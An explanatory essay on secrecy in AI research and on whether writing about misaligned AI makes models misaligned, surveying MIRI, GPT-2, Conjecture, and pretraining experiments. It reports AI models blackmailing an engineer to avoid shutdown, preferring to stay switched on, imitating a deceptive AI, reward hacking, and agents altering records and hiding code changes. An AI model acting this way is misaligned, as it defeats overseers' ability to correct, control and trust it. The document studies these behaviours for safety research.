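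Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the institute's main secret project had "largely failed". The project had aimed to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than standard machine learning. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a cause. Outsiders cannot determine why it failed because they have not seen the work. MIRI spent part of the next two years writing up its background views. In 2018 Soares had said that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone, but by the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority was public communication and policy. It placed more hope in international agreements to halt AI development than in solving alignment in time.

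OpenAI's best-known attempt to limit misuse by withholding a model began in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible English, but released only a smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program warn its maker before telling the public.

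Critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code, arguing that defenders needed to study the threat and that attackers could build their own model anyway. Two master's students at Brown University replicated a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that withholding the model was futile. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 eight months after announcing it.

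In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that both sides relied too heavily on the comparison with software flaws. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because programmers can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, an attack that works because people recognise each other by voice.

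Automatic detection helps less than it might seem to. When the Grover team used a detector to filter out Grover's more obvious fakes, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for cloned voices might require someone to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that researchers may as well publish because somebody else soon will. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which is also a sensible response to the unilateralist's curse. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They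 leave out the other benefits of open science and measure none of the effects. The contrast with computer security is convincing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was right to delay GPT-2.

Machine learning researchers were more open to publication restrictions than the arguments over GPT-2 might suggest. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of people who had published at two leading conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of it. Fifty-nine percent agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publication beforehand, though only 20 percent agreed strongly. Respondents also distinguished between ideas and working systems. Eighty-four percent said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only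 22 percent said the same of the trained model. OpenAI had withheld the trained model, which these researchers felt least obliged to share, while MIRI was withholding ideas.

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a more detailed policy on findings that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work. Staff had to mark every project secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list could discuss a secret project, while private projects could be shared within named groups and public ones with anyone. New work that might conceivably advance AI had to start out secret, and anyone who deliberately leaked information would be dismissed, including the company's leaders.

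Conjecture justified the lists by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, it is 74 percent. The policy also covered the company's interest in techniques that were already public, because that interest might draw others to them, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

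Before a private project could be made public, Conjecture required every member of the project to agree, and then a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom it was still recruiting. Because any member could veto publication, a team of five would, by the earlier calculation, block a publication worth +1 more often than not. Conjecture could argue that a leak might be catastrophic while a delay only slows useful work, but delay is also dangerous if that work is needed to prevent the catastrophe.

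### Stricter rules and their critics

In 2024 a LessWrong user argued that people should stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. The user reasoned that capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers and have more money, so an insight useful to both groups would speed up capabilities work more. The user thought this was dangerous because the outcome depends on which group succeeds first. The argument also applied to ideas that were already public, since drawing attention to them could still help capabilities researchers. The user said that alignment researchers with no private channel for their ideas should keep them to themselves or think about something else.

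One commenter replied that nobody can align AI without thinking about AI, and that people think badly in an atmosphere of paranoid secrecy. Another pointed out that it is hard to help capabilities by accident, because the field has a huge surplus of ideas, most of which fail, and researchers ignore new ones that arrive without strong evidence. Knowledge of which ideas work is scarce. The second objection seems better, and it also suggests where to draw the line, since a tested method for training models faster reveals that knowledge and a speculative post reveals little of it. A third commenter, who also opposed the plea, suggested that anyone who had confirmed such a method by experiment should think again before publishing it.

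*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that researchers keep quiet about anything that somebody else considers an exfohazard, unless they already knew it or later discover it for themselves. Researchers disagree about which findings are dangerous, and nobody knows who is right. It argues that if everyone feels free to repeat whatever seems harmless to them, either the dangerous findings will leak or people will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

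A commenter asked what happens if Alice describes her research to a colleague and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it is dangerous. Read literally, the rule would forbid the colleague from mentioning it. Since some people think almost everything about AI is dangerous, the rule would give everyone a veto over everyone else's work. The author replied that the rule was meant more narrowly and that its wording was ambiguous, and the commenter then restated it. The restated rule is close to the ordinary duty to keep a confidence. It binds only people who heard the information from someone who considered it dangerous, and only until they would have learned it anyway. In the five-person example, this reduces the number of possible vetoes from five to one and the chance of wrongly suppressing good work from 58 percent to 16 percent.

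The fullest case against secrecy came in 2023 from an alignment researcher who had once supported it. In his experience, people who believed they had a dangerous idea rarely searched the literature, because they did not intend to pursue it. Several times, he was told such an idea in confidence and found that it had been public for years and had produced mixed results. Secrecy had kept the person who told him from learning this. He argued that secrecy also brought prestige, since a person with a dangerous secret appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check. Inside organisations, access to secrets became a sign of status, and leaders could deflect questions by saying that their reasons were too dangerous to share.

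He would still have kept secret those ideas that had been shown to work on real systems at scale, advanced capabilities more than a typical conference paper does, were not already known, and had no particular value for safety.

This account rests on one person's observations, with no named cases or count of them. It is also unavoidably skewed, because he could judge only the secrets that people eventually told him, and the most dangerous ones may be the best kept. Meeting his standard of proof, which is to show that an idea works at scale, would require the capabilities research that the secrecy was meant to prevent. Soares had reported the opposite effect on thinking, with researchers becoming bolder when they worked in private. Both reports could be true, since secrecy may help people come up with ideas but leave them unable to tell which are good. If so, giving a small group of critics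 full access would be better than either publishing the work or telling no one.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* proposes a similar central organisation, open on the inside and closed to the outside, and complains that MIRI had not lived up to this. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described one reason in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She recalled that researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to ask an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. This practice predated the 2018 policy.

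One reader found it reasonable to keep ideas about building advanced AI off the internet, but "nuts" to keep them from colleagues who understood the danger. Another, who had spoken to many people involved, thought secrecy had been far worse at Leverage, a separate organisation to which Taylor had compared MIRI. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that Taylor had left out important information about the cause of the mental health problems she described. His comment eventually scored 382 points to her post's 61, and she answered him in *Occupational Infohazards*. Their dispute has little bearing on whether the rule against asking was a good one. Conjecture's policy was milder on this point, since it let employees say they were working on something secret.

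### Who decides, and for what reason

Under most of these arrangements, the people who hold a finding also judge whether it is too dangerous to release. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes giving that judgment to a review committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. For each restriction, the committee would have to set out who might misuse the material and how, the likely extent of the harm, whether partial release would be safe enough, the chosen level of access and when it would reconsider. Its members would sign a public log entry giving the kind of material withheld and the next review date.

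Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad, the committee was not independent or the review date had passed. At least half the members of the second committee would have to be new. Outsiders would still be unable to see the material, but they would know that it existed and who had withheld it. MIRI's policy offered outsiders no such procedure.

The log would also make it harder to pass off a commercial secret as a dangerous one. The two can look identical from outside. Conjecture's first examples of infohazards were code and techniques that train networks faster, which any AI company has reason to hide from competitors, whatever it thinks about safety. But a company worried about misuse can show its material to vetted outsiders who have no means of exploiting it, and can publish once a defence exists, while a company protecting its lead would want to wait until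 the lead was gone.

Navaie allows both kinds of withholding and places them on a single scale from full publication through redaction and controlled access to delayed release. The proposal follows the example of drug companies, which keep manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and side-effect data. AI companies would likewise have to release the evidence behind a safety claim even if they kept the model to themselves. The weak point is that the committee's form covers misuse but not trade secrets. A company with a purely commercial motive would therefore be tempted to invent a danger, and the outside reviewers would have to catch this.

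The procedure is untested, and a company that adopted it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Navaie sees the same problem with the whole code of research standards that includes the procedure. Navaie proposes that conferences accept major safety claims only with replication materials and reports of attempts to refute them, that funders set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety-research budgets to pay for such attempts, and that regulators write similar requirements into codes of practice.

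## Whether warnings about AI help to cause the harm, 2023 to 2026

MIRI and Conjecture restricted technical findings. Warnings that powerful AI may be dangerous usually contain none, but they could still do harm in two ways. They may convince ambitious people that AI is worth building, or they may end up in training data and teach models that AIs misbehave. The evidence for the first is anecdotal, while researchers have tested the second in experiments.

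### Founders and funders

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping the AI company DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces the tweet, presents it as a retort to Yudkowsky's attacks on AI developers, so Altman may not have meant it as careful history.

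Other accounts support the part about DeepMind. According to *Book Review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to America to look for seed money. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit conference, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who backed them. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also describes Yudkowsky's role in that meeting and his influence on Thiel's early AI investments. Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015.

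Yudkowsky helped DeepMind by making an introduction, not by giving a warning. Hagey adds that he first advocated speeding up "the singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, so some of his early influence came from enthusiasm. OpenAI is a better example if its founders acted partly out of worry about what DeepMind might build. Even then, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Hassabis and Legg, for example, were already looking for money when they met Thiel and might have found another investor. The warnings also drew people into safety research, and a fair account should include what those people achieved. Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard describes how warnings could cause harm, but a few meetings are too little evidence to judge how much harm they caused.

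Other alleged cases are weaker still. A contributor to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggests that Scott Alexander "summoned" Moloch, his name for destructive competition, because people at leading AI companies read his blog. The same collection quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing the belief in inevitable doom as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". One reader was unsure what he meant, but thought he might have meant that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the people who worry least will build it.

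### How a model could learn to misbehave from text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. To do this well, it has to continue a lawyer's letter as a lawyer would and an AI's speech as an AI would. Developers then post-train it on conversations to act as a helpful assistant. But when a prompt identifies the model as an AI assistant, all the text about AIs in its training data may affect its prediction of what such an assistant would do.

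A description of a behaviour in the training data can be enough to make a model adopt it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions a model whose training data included the statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to writing about AI risk. He argued that a powerful model is more likely to adopt bad goals if its pretraining text includes blog posts forecasting that such models will have them. The general hypothesis, that training a model on text about misaligned AI makes it more misaligned, is called **self-fulfilling misalignment**. Turner wanted companies to test it and to act quickly if the tests supported it. He later told Transformer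 that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

Anthropic had already seen something similar in an early version of its Claude 4 model, which sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in the company's own published experiments and even mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken producer from them. Anthropic thought the model had probably learned this from the published transcripts, and took extra measures to remove the behaviour. But those transcripts showed an AI deceiving people at length, which essays arguing that AIs might deceive people usually don't do.

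It is also hard to tell which training texts produce a given behaviour. In one study, researchers estimated which passages had most influenced a model's statement that it would rather stay switched on. The top passage was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the second was a story without AI, about an exhausted man facing a snake.

### The first controlled test

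Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining, a final stage with higher-quality text. One model received ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. The other two received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, including mock research papers, news articles and science fiction. These documents showed AIs in dangerous situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

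The researchers then asked 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or make it appear to comply while being loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

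| Training text | Misaligned answers, main questions | Misaligned answers, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model supports Turner's hypothesis, because it did better on both sets. The extra bad examples support it only weakly, because they raised the rate by six points on situations the documents described and made no difference on the rest. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so many examples of rogue AIs that more of them add little. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions.

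After post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to find and suppress. An earlier version of the work, described in a LessWrong post also called *Alignment Pretraining*, found the opposite, with 60 percent misaligned answers from the model trained on such text and 46 percent from the ordinary model. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier model was given the bad examples only in midtraining, and the revised study also found that some ways of adding them left a model worse after post-training. If so, the harm depends on when a model is trained on such text as well as on how much.

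The benefit of good examples lasted better. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they only chose between written options. A model that picks the honest answer in a quiz might still act dishonestly when it has a task to finish. The researchers also lacked the resources to train several copies of each model and see how much the results vary by chance. One commenter suspected that the good examples worked so well because they resembled the test questions. The held-out questions only partly address this objection, since they have the same format and cover similar dangers. Consistent with the commenter's suspicion, the researchers had much less success with long fictional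 stories about kind AIs, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion.

The main obstacle to drawing conclusions about warnings is that the filter removed news, fiction, technical discussion and safety essays together, so nobody can tell how much of the 14-point improvement came from removing writing by people who worry about AI. Removing so much may also have left the model with little idea of what an AI is. On a personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the ordinary model on traits such as narcissism, which the researchers attribute to its answers being closer to random guessing.

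### Larger models and longer training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which AIs behave well, and a second on 230,000 in which AIs behave badly. A third copy received none of the documents. The researchers then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

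On the original two-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts, though the gaps were smaller. The pattern did not hold in tests that were less like the documents. In five of seven conversation tests, the versions that had read about good and bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version that had read about neither. In tests where the model had to act, including coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

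OpenAI suggests that any discussion of misalignment, good or bad, may make the subject more salient to the model, so that later training teaches it good behaviour more efficiently. That would also explain why bad examples helped in the original study. This explanation is only a guess, but the result counts against the simple view that a model imitates whatever AIs it has read about. OpenAI used a single collection of documents and added them late, so other texts might have a stronger effect.

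*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing of training material mattered. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. In about a tenth of the documents, they inserted short first-person comments in which an assistant judged the text by a written set of values. A model that read these comments from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than one that read them only at the end. The advantage was 19 percentage points, but only about 4 in a smaller model trained on less text. Late comments were enough to make the model resist users' attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Tice and colleagues had found that material added late in training could provide most of the benefit, so the best timing probably depends on the documents and on what the test measures. Minder and colleagues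 did not try adding stories about bad AIs, and no experiment so far has removed only writing about AI safety.

### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

The dispute became public in May 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. The highest blackmail rate for a Claude model was 96 percent, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary of the later research.

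In the technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) thought it more likely that Claude's tendency to blackmail came from pretraining and post-training had failed to remove it than that post-training had accidentally encouraged it. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own, it may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Differences of this kind persisted through further training.

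Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. On X, Anthropic said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Ars Technica (2026) wrote more bluntly in a headline that Anthropic "blames dystopian sci-fi". Many people on X concluded that writing about dangerous AI had caused the danger.

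A LessWrong essay, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, objected that the evidence did not establish hyperstition, the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence. The essay agreed that models pick up behaviour in pretraining, but Claude could have learned blackmail from stories about human employees who fear losing their jobs. It could also have recognised that the compromising emails in the test scenario were there to be used, or later training might have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many stories about good AIs might suppress the behaviour whichever explanation was right. The treatment that worked best used conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, rather than these stories.

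The critic also argued that people who believe the claim will press critics of AI companies to keep quiet, though most of the writers in question had no idea that anyone would train an AI on their work. Anthropic chooses its training data, the critic said, so it would be at fault if it built a dangerous AI from *Terminator* scripts.

Defenders replied that a remedy can work whatever caused the behaviour, so the success of the advice conversations is little evidence of where the blackmail came from. The stories did show that changes to a model's expectations can survive later training, which makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. One defender admitted that this evidence was inconclusive and thought that the contrived scenario had probably mattered too. Several pointed out that the researchers had never told anyone to stop writing, and that the disputed sentence appeared in a follow-up post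 on X. Some agreed that companies are responsible for filtering their data.

The critic is right about the evidence. Kutasov and colleagues make a good case that the behaviour came from pretraining, but they did not compare stories about evil AIs with stories about human blackmailers. "Most likely" is a fair way to describe a hypothesis in a technical post. The statement on X began with "we believe", but it left most readers thinking Anthropic had proved the hypothesis. The complaint about silencing applies more to the people who repeated the claim than to Anthropic, although the company did little to correct them.

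### Silence, filtering or better examples

Turner himself advised companies to change how they train AI and leave human conversation alone. He doubted that self-censorship could make much difference among trillions of training tokens, and the figures from Tice and colleagues support his doubt. Their documents about misbehaving AI came to 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to more than a million essays of 3,000 words, and raised misaligned answers by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. A single essay could matter more if thousands of sites copied it, but staying silent now would not remove existing stories such as *2001* from the internet. If people didn't discuss how models might go wrong, no company would know what to filter. Self-fulfilling misalignment is therefore a poor reason to stop publishing warnings, whatever the case for withholding technical findings. Website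 owners who are still worried can ask companies not to let their crawlers copy their pages.

Filtering removes old texts as well as new ones, but it also removes useful knowledge. A model with no knowledge of AI risk would be worse at helping with safety research or advising governments. Models sometimes learn to game the measure of success, which researchers call reward hacking, and a model that had never read about this might learn worse lessons from being rewarded for it. A co-author of Tice and colleagues' study said the team did not recommend general filtering. A narrower filter makes more sense. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that companies should remove discussions of security measures, so that a misaligned model would have to work out how to evade them itself and might give itself away by mistake. Companies could also keep stories of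 harmful AI in the data but label them as bad examples.

Adding examples of well-behaved AIs to training data has the best experimental support. It lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 points in Tice and colleagues' study, and developers can do it late in training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by training models on documents that discuss the rules their developers want them to follow. OpenAI did not get the same improvement when it tested how models act. This suggests that explaining a model's values may work better than telling it about AIs that behave well, though the OpenAI models also lacked safety training.

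Critics on LessWrong doubt that any of this will be enough for a much more capable AI. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so such an AI could work out that taking control is useful without having read about it. Good examples might then remove the early signs of trouble but not the motive. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but a later study on Anthropic's research blog found AI agents altering records and hiding code changes in other simulated workplaces.
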